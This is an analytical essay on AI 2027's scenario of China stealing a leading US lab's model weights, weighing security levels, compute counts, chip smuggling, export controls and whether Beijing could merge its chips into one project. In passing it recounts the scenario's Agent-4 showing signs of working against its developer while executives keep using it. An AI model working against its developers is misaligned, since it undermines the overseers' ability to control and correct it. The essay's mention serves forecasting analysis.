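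### Why China steals the weights only once

Agent-2 is the only model whose weights China takes, and this follows from the authors' forecast of OpenBrain's security. They use a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation, which ranks defences by the attackers they could reliably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and rogue insiders, level 4 the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations. Dean grades the protection of weights separately from the protection of secrets:

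| Date | OpenBrain's weights | OpenBrain's secrets |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | level 2 | level 2 |
| December 2026 | level 3 | level 2 |
| April 2027 | level 3 | level 3 |
| August 2027 | level 4 | level 3 |
| December 2027 | level 5 | level 5 |

In February 2027 the weights are still at level 3, which isn't meant to stop a state. The theft makes the US government step in, and Dean estimates that even a top-priority effort would need about twelve months to get from level 3 to level 5. Secrets stay exposed for longer than the weights because they are much smaller and hundreds of employees know them, so China keeps learning OpenBrain's methods for six months after it can no longer take the weights.

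OpenBrain also makes a quick change after the theft, so that copying its next model would take a thief more than three months. AI 2027 describes whether to include a second theft as a close call. It leaves one out partly because China is only two or three months behind by then, so it has little to gain from an operation that has become much more difficult.

The scenario's weak point is detection, because the security response depends on OpenBrain noticing the theft, which it does immediately in the story. Dean polled ten participants in a security workshop, who gave a 47% chance that the US government would learn of such a theft within a month, and a 33% chance that, once it knew, it would urgently raise security to level 5 within six months. Dean raised the first figure slightly because he expected the government to watch more closely while AI was advancing this fast, and he settled on twelve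 months for the response. Ten people is a very small sample, but their answers suggest that assuming a single theft is optimistic about American security. A thief whose first theft went unnoticed could return for the next model, which would change the arithmetic much more than a few months' difference in the starting gap.

### How the forecast has held up

In February 2026, AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, checked its predictions against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Lifland and his colleagues calculated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the forecast, then averaged the results by category. Overall, progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, but seven of them concerned compute, which the group did not want to dominate the result.

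OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, and growth in compute was mostly on pace. But the speed-up of AI research by AI was well behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large it was in early 2025. Of the predictions they checked, this one matters most for a theft, because it concerns how much a stolen model can speed up the thief's research.

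By August 2026 the estimate had risen, with AI Futures Project putting the pace at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's and Kokotajlo settling on about 75%. If that pace continued, an "automated coder", a system so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, would arrive in mid-2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain has a slightly stronger system in March 2027.

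Slower progress doesn't change the ratio of the thief's speed to the developer's, but it gives a slower thief more time to fall behind. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the five months between March and August would become nearly seven, and a thief moving at half the developer's speed would end up 3.3 months further behind than it started, instead of 2.5.

The part about China has fared worse. In the section "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government begins to consolidate the country's AI companies in mid-2026. In August 2026, a follow-up by the same team said that this did not seem to have happened yet. The team were not experts on China, but thought they would probably have heard if the government had merged the projects and made compute a top priority. This is only weak evidence against the storyline, because at three-quarters of the scenario's pace, an event due in mid-2026 would happen towards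 the end of the year. The theft was not due until February 2027 even on the original schedule, so if none happens by the end of 2026, that would be little evidence about whether the scenario is right.

They thought China's share of world compute was still about 12%, as in the story. The two published versions of the August update give different estimates of the gap between the countries. The one on the group's site gives about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a copy on a discussion forum, gives about four months but suggests that this is too small. A four-month gap would mean that China already had a model comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the authors doubted that it did.

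The story differs from real events in two other ways that affect a theft. In the story, OpenBrain's security reaches level 3 during 2026. The authors think Anthropic and OpenAI fall short of that level because neither is secure against current AI agents, although the protection of the weights alone may be better. OpenBrain's American competitors are also three to nine months behind it in the story, whereas the February grading put the leading American companies within about two months of each other. A thief would have several companies worth stealing from, and passing its victim would not necessarily put it ahead of the others.

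### Criticisms of the theft storyline

A common complaint about scenarios is that every added detail makes the whole less likely. Lifland accepts this in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. He says that the authors tried to get the main points right, such as the timing and the role of government, but had to fill in specifics they knew were individually unlikely because they wanted a concrete story that other people could disagree with. That is a fair defence of most of the details, but the story couldn't easily do without the theft. Lifland says that China was well behind before the theft and that the theft makes the race close.

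Much of the plot also depends on the two-month lag. In September OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, which shows signs of working against the company, and the executives refuse mainly because DeepCent is just two months behind. At half speed, DeepCent's lag in October would be between 3 and 4.5 months. Lifland's summary in the interview puts China "a few months behind", which would cover most of that range, and a story need not be accurate to the month. But an extra month or two would roughly double the time the committee had to decide what to do, and a hopeful ending was hard to write with so little time.

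The 10% share of compute is another assumption that doesn't follow from the theft alone. DeepCent would need almost all of China's AI chips to reach it. If DeepCent had only half of them, it would have a quarter of OpenBrain's compute, and at λ = 1 its lag in August would be 3.75 months plus the starting gap. A government that had just stolen such a model would have good reason to gather the chips to run it, even if it had not started before, but this would take time, and OpenBrain's lead would grow in the meantime.

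In the story, the two sides also sabotage each other's research, which the speed-ratio formula leaves out. The American attacks just after the theft do little damage, but by December 2027 Dean expects sabotage to slow DeepCent by 40% and OpenBrain by only 5%. That would cut a speed ratio of 0.5 to about 0.3. A thief working at half its victim's speed could in principle use sabotage to overtake, but it would have to slow the victim by more than half. Dean expects Chinese sabotage to do far less than that, because China's models are worse at hacking than OpenBrain's. He is less sure about 2028, but tentatively expects defence to have the advantage on both sides.

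## Count the chips each side has

Most of what happens after the theft in AI 2027 follows from the assumption that DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute. That assumption comes from an early 2025 forecast, and there are now better estimates of how many chips each side has. Most of these estimates are in H100-equivalents (H100e), a chip's operations per second divided by those of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip.

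### The 2025 case that a Chinese thief stays behind

AI Futures Project defended its assumptions in *Why America Wins* (2025), a reply to readers who thought the scenario underestimated China. It argued that the United States can restrict chip sales to China, as it has since 2022, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the best chips with equipment from the United States and its allies. The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China about 15% and everyone else 10%. It expected those shares to hold through 2027, even with continued smuggling and more Chinese production.

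It also estimated that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies. On these figures, American companies were adding about 6.4 times as much compute (4 × 1.6). They already had five times as much, so the conclusion that the gap would stay about the same seems to slightly underestimate the future American lead.

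The five-to-one advantage is between nations, and no developer has a whole nation's chips. By the group's estimate, Google had about 15% of world compute and did not use all of it for AI, OpenAI had 5–10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the scenario, China therefore gathers 10% of world compute, two-thirds of its total, into a single project, while the leading American project grows to 15–20%. The thief then has between half and two-thirds of the victim's compute. If both sides put the same share into research, the thief's speed ratio is 0.5 to 0.67 at λ = 1 and 0.71 to 0.82 at λ = 0.5.

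This is the best-developed case that a Chinese thief would stay behind, and some of its assumptions favour the thief. It assumes that the United States keeps enforcing its controls poorly, and that China merges almost all its compute by 2027 while American companies stay separate. If any of these assumptions fails, the American lead grows. However, the thief would benefit if the leading American project had a smaller share than the assumed 15–20%.

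### How much compute China can use

The most detailed public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter and research group that covers Chinese technology. It adds up the chips that Chinese developers get in different ways.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
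| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the world's stock, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at around 20 million H100e. ChinaTalk also estimated the total from the chips needed to train and serve China's models and got nearly the same answer, but it claims to be right only within an order of magnitude.

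More than a third of the total is outside China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but until recently they could apparently rent time on them in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule against this practice. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts as about 15,800 of these units in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, so the limit is about 760 H100s, far too few for a frontier developer. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

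A thief probably couldn't have relied on rented chips anyway, because running a stolen model in someone else's data centre risks discovery and the owner's government can cut off access. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's count falls to 1.8 million, or 9% of the world's stock. That is close to the newest estimate from customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

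Other estimates of China's share of world compute run from 5% to 15%, depending partly on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the background to a scenario about Europe, takes its Chinese figures from Epoch's data on chip owners. It gives China 11.5% measured by the electricity the chips draw, but only about 5% measured in H100e, because Chinese-made chips use more power for the same work. The 5% probably leaves out smuggled chips, since China's legal and domestic chips alone come to about 6% by Epoch's figures. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, said in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* that the rest of the world had 10 to 12 times as much compute as China, even with rented chips included. ChinaTalk's own count, in the table, implies about six times as much.

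According to a Chinese government speech cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's count, the country had 1.59 million petaFLOP/s of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations per second). If that figure is for 8-bit operations, the basis for H100e, it equals 0.8 million H100e. If it is for 16-bit operations, of which an H100 performs half as many per second, it equals 1.6 million, close to ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China.

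Counts that rely on known data centres are probably too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) used such a count and treated its Chinese data as a lower bound because they covered only verified systems.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the least certain part of any count of the chips inside China. Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

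Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100e, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. It then estimated how many sellers operate in China's grey market and how much each one sells, which gave 700,000. Both methods draw on journalists' reports, so the two results support each other less than it seems. The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch uses a range of 10% to 80% for this share, with a median of 25% that draws on evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud.

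ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 is well within Epoch's range. Such estimates are unstable, and a single case can change them substantially. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

### Legal exports and the H200

American policy on legal exports changed direction several times in two years. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip. Rules published in January 2026 capped shipments to China at 50% of the number shipped to American customers. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the change would "significantly boost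 China's AI capabilities". The Commerce Department argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology.

China also delayed the chips. By May 2026 ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, but they pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which wants them to use domestic processors. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that later in the year several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000, and that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. An H200 performs about as many operations as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong would increase the compute inside China by about a third.

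Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Any estimate of China's legal imports therefore needs a date, and any estimate of what China could import next year depends mostly on guesses about politics.

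### What the ratings leave out

H100e counts use chips' rated performance, which may be higher than what the chips deliver. In ChinaTalk's count, half of the compute inside China comes from Chinese chips, mostly Huawei's, and nobody outside China has tested how much of their rated performance they deliver in large clusters. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them. If Chinese chips delivered, for illustration, half of their rated performance, the 1.8 million H100e inside China would fall to less than 1.4 million. Smuggled chips may also deliver less than their rated performance, since Nvidia won't service them.

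Chinese developers seem to train on restricted chips. A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Those chips could have been smuggled into China or rented abroad.

The ratings understate China's capacity to run models. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power, so ChinaTalk counts China's 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at running models. If each H20 counted as one H100, China would have about 3.1 million H100e for running copies of a stolen model, compared with 1.8 million on the usual count. Epoch AI notes that H100e are most accurate for training. A thief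 with many H20s might therefore run a large automated workforce and still lack the chips for its experiments.

### One developer against one nation

Companies that develop the leading models rent much of their compute, so lists of chip owners are a poor guide to how much they use. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each developer was using at that date, both to serve customers and to do research.

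| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3% |

The last column, added here, uses the world stock of 20 million. No American developer was near the 15–20% that *Why America Wins* expected for the leading project in 2026 and 2027. If China had put all of its 1.8 million H100e into one project, that project would have matched OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. With two-thirds of them, the proportion in the 2025 argument, it would have had about 70% as much compute as OpenAI and as much as Anthropic.

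On these figures, the case that a Chinese thief would stay behind is weaker than its proponents thought. A thief could also choose a victim that is strong in research but has fewer chips. However, the comparison counts chips that currently belong to many companies as if a state could use them, and it covers a single point in time, while the stock of chips is growing very quickly.

### This year's chips outweigh the old ones

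The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, about 60% of all the compute ever sold was sold in the past twelve months. A country's share of the existing stock therefore reflects what it could buy in the past, and soon goes out of date. If a country has 10% of the stock but gets only 4% of new chips, its share falls to 6.4% after one year and about 5% after two.

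China produces far less AI compute than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, limits Huawei's output. Without foreign supplies, that output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of an H100, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up.

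*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 forum post, complained that AI 2027's forecast almost ignored Chinese chip production. It argued that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 chips, could in principle match Nvidia's hardware within one to three years, leaving cost aside. But the system is expensive to make, since an analysis cited by AI Futures Project found that it needs about twice the wafer area and twice the memory area of Nvidia's equivalent for the same performance, even with Taiwanese wafers and Korean memory.

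In a rough projection, the world's stock grows 2.5 times, to 50 million H100e, by the end of 2026. Nvidia had sold about two-thirds of the stock at the end of 2025. If it also sells two-thirds of the 30 million new H100e, Huawei makes less than 0.8 million. Other Chinese chipmakers might add 0.2 million, and smuggling another 0.5 million if it continues at Epoch's median rate for 2025. China starts with about 2 million, using ChinaTalk's count with Epoch's higher figure for smuggling. These additions would bring it to about 3.5 million, plus 0.6 million if Beijing admits the H200s in Hong Kong. If China instead keeps the 10% share Epoch estimates, it would have 5 million.

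OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If its capacity also triples, it will reach 5.2 million H100 equivalents. A Chinese project with two-thirds of the country's chips would then have 2.3 to 3.3 million, or 45–64% of OpenAI's compute. If the ratio of Anthropic's compute to OpenAI's were the same as a year earlier, the project would have 66–94% of Anthropic's.

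The newer data give about the same ratio as *Why America Wins*, although both projects are smaller than it expected. The thief has about half the leading developer's compute, though the true figure could be considerably higher or lower. If both put the same share of compute into research, the thief's speed ratio against OpenAI is 0.45 to 0.64 at λ = 1 and 0.67 to 0.8 at λ = 0.5. The ratio could be nearly 1 against a victim with fewer chips than OpenAI. It would exceed 1 only if the thief had nearly all of China's chips, or if the victim put a much smaller share of its compute into research than the thief did.

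### If the decisive period falls in the 2030s

AI Futures Project said its argument had a time limit. It expected the decisive period in 2027 and 2028, when SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would still be catching up with TSMC. It agreed that if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s, "China will be in a strong position". It thought China might make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if America kept enforcing its export controls poorly, but only by the late 2030s if America enforced them well and extended them to chipmaking equipment and components.

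Epoch's estimates make a quick recovery look less likely than that, since they show Huawei falling further behind Nvidia through 2028. Europe 2031 forecasts that China's share will rise to about 15% by 2031, but that figure is based on electricity use, which overstates China's share of computing power because Chinese chips do less computation per watt.

Electricity affects the count only when a country has more chips than it can power. China has a big advantage in energy, but by Europe 2031's figures it needs about two and a half times as much power as the rest of the world for the same compute, so it uses part of that advantage to make up for worse chips. AI Futures Project thinks the United States can find enough power through 2028 but agrees that a later date favours China. If power became the limit, it would constrain the victim first, and chips the victim could not power should not count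 towards its total.

A later date also lengthens the lag at which a slower thief settles. With compute growing fourfold a year, that lag was six months for a thief with half the victim's research compute. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in world compute will slow from about 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times by 2031. The same thief would settle about ten and a half months behind at 2.2 times, and about three years behind at 1.25 times. So when growth is slower, any remaining deficit in chips leaves the thief further behind. China's strong position in the 2030s depends on its nearly closing the gap in compute by then.

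### Thieves with more compute than their victims

Some thieves wouldn't have fewer chips than the victim, so the standard objection to overtaking doesn't apply to them. The clearest examples are large companies in the victim's own country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's stock, of which about 3.4 million were running. Google DeepMind used less than half of the running chips, and the rest served cloud customers (including Anthropic) and Google's other products. Meta owned 2.3 million and gave its AI laboratory about 1 million. A company like this could greatly increase its research compute within months if it prioritized AI research over its other business.

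The table applies the earlier formulas to pairs of this size. The names indicate only how much compute each side has, not what any company would do. In each case the thief starts three months behind, has the victim's algorithmic secrets, and puts the same share of its compute into research.

| Thief's compute | Victim's compute | Ratio | Draws level after (λ = 1) | Draws level after (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
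| OpenAI's | Anthropic's | 1.5 | 6.5 months | 14 months |
| All of Google's running chips | OpenAI's | 2.0 | 3.1 months | 7.5 months |
| All of Google's running chips | Anthropic's | 2.9 | 1.6 months | 4.3 months |
| OpenAI's | 1% of world compute | 8.7 | 0.4 months | 1.5 months |

To win the earlier twelve-month race, the thief needed more than 1.33 times the victim's research compute at λ = 1 and more than 1.78 times at λ = 0.5. A thief the size of OpenAI would therefore beat a victim the size of Anthropic only at λ = 1. A thief with all of Google's running chips would win at either value.

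These results probably overstate a corporate thief's chances. Google couldn't take its chips back from cloud customers without breaking contracts, and a company that robbed a domestic rival would face courts and its own employees, whom a state can silence more easily. But the leading American companies are only a couple of months apart, so the starting gap may be smaller than three months. The thief might also have improvements that the victim lacks. Overtaking therefore seems more plausible for a large domestic rival than for China, though most warnings about theft are about China.

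The last row of the table describes the United States stealing from a foreign leader. AI Futures Project put DeepSeek's share of world compute at barely 1% in 2025. If a company of that size took the lead and kept its models closed, as in Greenblatt's hypothetical case, an American developer that stole its model and methods could pass it within weeks or months, even at λ = 0.5. The Chinese government could respond by giving the company more chips, but China holds about 10% of world compute and the United States 72%. Even all of China's compute would be less than a third of what American companies could gather.

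A leading European developer would be in an even weaker position. Europe has about 5% of world compute by Europe 2031's estimate, and China has 11% by power draw. Measured in H100 equivalents, they have roughly equal shares, so whether a Chinese thief would have more compute than a European victim depends on the unit.

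## Judge whether a state could merge its nation's chips into one project

A Chinese thief comes close to its victim in the counts above only if China puts two-thirds of its chips into one project. Those chips now belong to many companies, which use them for their own models and customers. Compute consolidation means the state takes over the chips, or at least decides what they run.

### Why merging could reverse the count

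The United States has far more chips than China, but no American developer has most of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the five American developers with the most compute probably used less than half together. The rest served cloud customers, recommendation systems and smaller companies. A country with a seventh of America's chips could therefore run one of the world's largest projects if it took chips from everyone else at home. A theft makes merging chips more tempting, because merged chips are of limited use to a country that doesn't know how to build a frontier model.

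AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that China will unify its chips in one national effort. China's share of world compute stays at about 13%, but the portion used for its most advanced AI development rises from 2% of world compute to 12% by the end of 2027.

If a country has 15% of the world's compute and merges two-thirds of it, its project has 10% of the world's compute. The table compares this project with victims of two sizes. It also covers a country that starts with only 10%, which is Epoch's estimate for China. Both sides put the same share of their compute into research.

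| Country's share of world compute | Share merged | Victim's share | Speed ratio if λ = 1 | Speed ratio if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | two-thirds | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 15% | two-thirds | 20% | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 10% | two-thirds | 10% | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 10% | two-thirds | 20% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 15% | all | 10% | 1.5 | 1.22 |

Merging two-thirds of its country's chips would at best give the thief as much compute as the victim. To win the earlier twelve-month race against a victim with 10% of world compute, the thief would need 13.3% of world compute at λ = 1, or nearly nine-tenths of its country's chips. At λ = 0.5 it would need 17.8%, which is more than the country has.

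A state's chance to match a developer by merging its nation's chips is also shrinking. In an illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing their compute a third faster than the world as a whole. At that rate, a developer with 10% of world compute would have 13% after one year and 18% after two. A merged project that stayed at 10% would start equal to the developer but have only 0.75 times its compute after one year and 0.56 times after two.

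### Taking control of private data centres

The state first needs enough power over data centre owners to choose whose work they run, and Chinese leaders probably have it. In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* set out three ways Beijing might respond when a Chinese company builds a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In the most restrictive, the government keeps the real model for itself, treats its developer as the national champion, and helps "persuade" other developers to sign over their compute, including chips in Southeast Asia. The companies go along because they remember Didi and Ant Group, two technology companies that regulators had punished.

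Four members of the ChinaTalk team put the chance of this scenario at 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. Their estimates are for the whole scenario, in which the government pools chips to control a dangerous Chinese model. A government that had just stolen a model able to do AI research would have a stronger reason to pool chips.

The state would have trouble bringing some chips into the project. It has much less power over chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the owners of smuggled chips have reasons not to disclose them.

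A slower but easier method is to leave existing chips alone and send all new ones to the project. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, cites official figures that China's AI compute grew 146% in the year to September 2026, which would make about 59% of it less than a year old. The rougher projection in the previous section gives about 43% for 2026. So a state that controlled the supply of new chips could have around half of the national total in one project after a year.

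### Linking chips at many sites

The merged chips would be spread across dozens of sites. China had 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each by September 2026, according to the same official figures, and its industry ministry now plans clusters of 100,000 or more. A project with two-thirds of China's projected stock at the end of 2026 would have about 2.3 million H100e. If each chip had half the performance of an H100, the project would fill 46 sites of 100,000 chips. Each site would have 50,000 H100e, compared with about 300,000 at Colossus 1, a single American data centre.

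Moving all the chips to one place would take them out of use until they were reinstalled, and the site would need enough power and cooling before they arrived. According to Epoch, the American cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and later that year that it needed only weeks. A state moving old chips from many owners would presumably be slower.

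A state could instead leave the chips in place and change who uses them. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from its competitor xAI. This shows that a developer can turn over a very large site to a rival by contract, though in this case both companies wanted the deal.

The harder problem is getting distant sites to work on the same training run. In October 2026 Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at the state-backed Purple Mountain Laboratories, proposed a national network that would pool scattered computing centres into "one immense supercomputer". His article appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, and Ginger River translated it in *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. Liu writes that in Chinese tests, large models were trained across sites 2,000 kilometres apart at 98% of single-site efficiency.

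If this were true at full scale, a merged project would lose almost nothing to distance. But Liu advocates the network, and a good result with a small number of chips might not carry over to a million. He also warns that on conventional networks, losing more than 0.5% of data packets halves transmission efficiency and losing more than 1% reduces it almost to zero. He thinks the links between eastern and western China urgently need to improve.

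Separate sites would find it hard to exchange updates quickly enough to train one model together. AI 2027 forecast that frontier models of early 2027 would have about ten trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). At one byte per parameter, a full set of updates is roughly 80 trillion bits. A line that carries 800 billion bits per second, the faster of the two standard speeds in China's newest network plan, would take about 100 seconds to send them. If each training step took ten seconds, the sites would spend most of their time waiting unless they had many such lines, compressed the updates or exchanged them less often. Compressing updates or exchanging them less often may make the training less effective.

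Most research doesn't need all the chips in one place. Dean forecasts that at the end of 2027 a leading company will use only 20% of its compute for training runs. Another 63% will go to generating training data, running experiments and running automated researchers, and a project can divide most of that work among separate sites, except for experiments nearly as large as the frontier model itself. American developers also have their chips spread across sites. Dean noted that OpenAI rented from at least three providers in 2024 and seemed to have one cluster of about 100,000 H100s, and he thought it unlikely that its sites were well enough connected for a larger training run. So having chips in many places is less of a handicap for the thief than it may seem, and the victim shares part of it.

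### Mixed chips and incompatible software

A merged Chinese project would inherit several generations of Nvidia chips, Huawei's Ascend chips and the products of smaller Chinese companies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, says these platforms are relatively closed and that moving a model from one to another is costly. It considers poor compatibility between chip types a major obstacle to using China's compute flexibly.

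Chinese chipmakers have made progress in adapting models to their chips. Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026) reports that more than ten of them had adapted SenseNova Loop-9B, a model from the Chinese company SenseTime, by the day of its release in November 2026. But the model was probably small, judging by its name, and the chipmakers could work with its developer, which a thief couldn't do. A thief may also have to rewrite software made for chips it doesn't own, since Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. Any months this work takes count toward the starting gap.

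The project could avoid some of the trouble by giving each type of chip its own job, such as training on its best Nvidia chips and running automated researchers on H20s, which are good at running models. Nobody outside China can say how much efficiency a national pool would still lose. For example, if merged chips did 30% less useful work than the victim's, a project with 10% of world compute would have the equivalent of 7%. Against a victim with 10%, its speed ratio would fall from 1 to 0.7 at λ = 1, or to 0.84 at λ = 0.5.

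The loss has to be measured against the performance the victim achieves, which is also far below the rated maximum. Dean assumes that even a leading developer gets only 30–40% of its chips' rated performance.

### Taking chips from customers

A country can't give two-thirds of its AI chips to one project without interrupting many services. Global Times reports that China's daily use of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, reached about 500 trillion in June 2026, nearly four times as many as the previous December. One official expects running models for users to take 85% of China's AI compute by 2030.

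Chinese leaders also care about these services. Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of reporting by *The New York Times*, describes a leadership that prioritises using AI in factories, hospitals and schools over developing the general-purpose AI that American companies pursue. Taking the chips would set back Beijing's current policy and leave the country's other developers with little compute. In ChinaTalk's scenario, those developers progress only slowly after signing over their compute.

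Some of China's capacity is idle, however. According to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*, a Russian report that draws on the *South China Morning Post*, data centres in the country's west stand unused and struggle to find buyers. The state could take these first with little disruption. But they are connected to the rest by the weak links that Liu describes, so they would suit separate experiments better than a shared training run.

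### Hiding and defending the project

Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk thinks secrecy would be easier than people assume. Satellites can find data centres but can't show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used, so a state could hide a secret system among ordinary ones. China also has experience hiding large projects. It kept its nuclear weapons and satellite programme highly classified in its early years, and under Mao it built industrial cities in remote regions to hide them from American and Soviet observers. Zhang thinks the people would be harder to hide, because China has few leading AI researchers, they know one another, and many have lived abroad.

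A project that took most of the country's chips would be harder to keep secret, since thousands of customers would lose capacity at about the same time. Secrecy also makes it harder to link the chips. A project spread over many ordinary-looking sites is difficult to find and destroy, but it needs fast lines between the sites, and an opponent could listen in or interfere on any of them. One large site is easier to guard against spies and hackers, but much easier to locate and attack.

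### Merging after the theft is usually too late

The months spent merging the chips hurt the thief more than the lost efficiency does, because the victim keeps working. In the earlier twelve-month race, the thief won by only a month, and it had its chips ready on the first day.

Suppose instead that a single company starts the work at a quarter of the victim's speed, and the state takes six months to merge enough chips to reach 1.5 times the victim's speed. The company does 1.5 months' work in that time. The remaining 10.5 months' work takes another seven months, so the thief finishes in month 13, four months after the victim. To win, the state would have to complete the merger in about five weeks.

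AI 2027 allows much more time, since DeepCent's merger starts more than six months before the theft and takes about a year. A state that wanted to overtake the developer would also have to start pooling its chips before the theft, either in preparation for it or for other reasons. China's public computing policy could be one such reason.

### What China has done by December 2026

China has been connecting its data centres since February 2022, when it launched "East Data, West Computing", a project to process data from the crowded east in the west, where land and energy are cheaper. It now has eight national hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Policy moved quickly in 2026:

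- In July, officials and engineers presented a plan, meant to last decades, for one national grid that would supply computing as a public utility, as Zhang (2026), in *National computing grid to become 'public utility'*, reports.
- In September, the industry ministry set a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI compute by 2030, more than four times the level of June 2026.
- In October, the party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, called for an integrated national computing network. Xi Jinping visited one of the hubs a week later, praised its growth and warned against disorderly expansion.
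- On 26 November, three government bodies published a plan for communications networks that includes a unified national platform to monitor and schedule computing resources, according to Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks, Eyes 6G Rollout* (2026).

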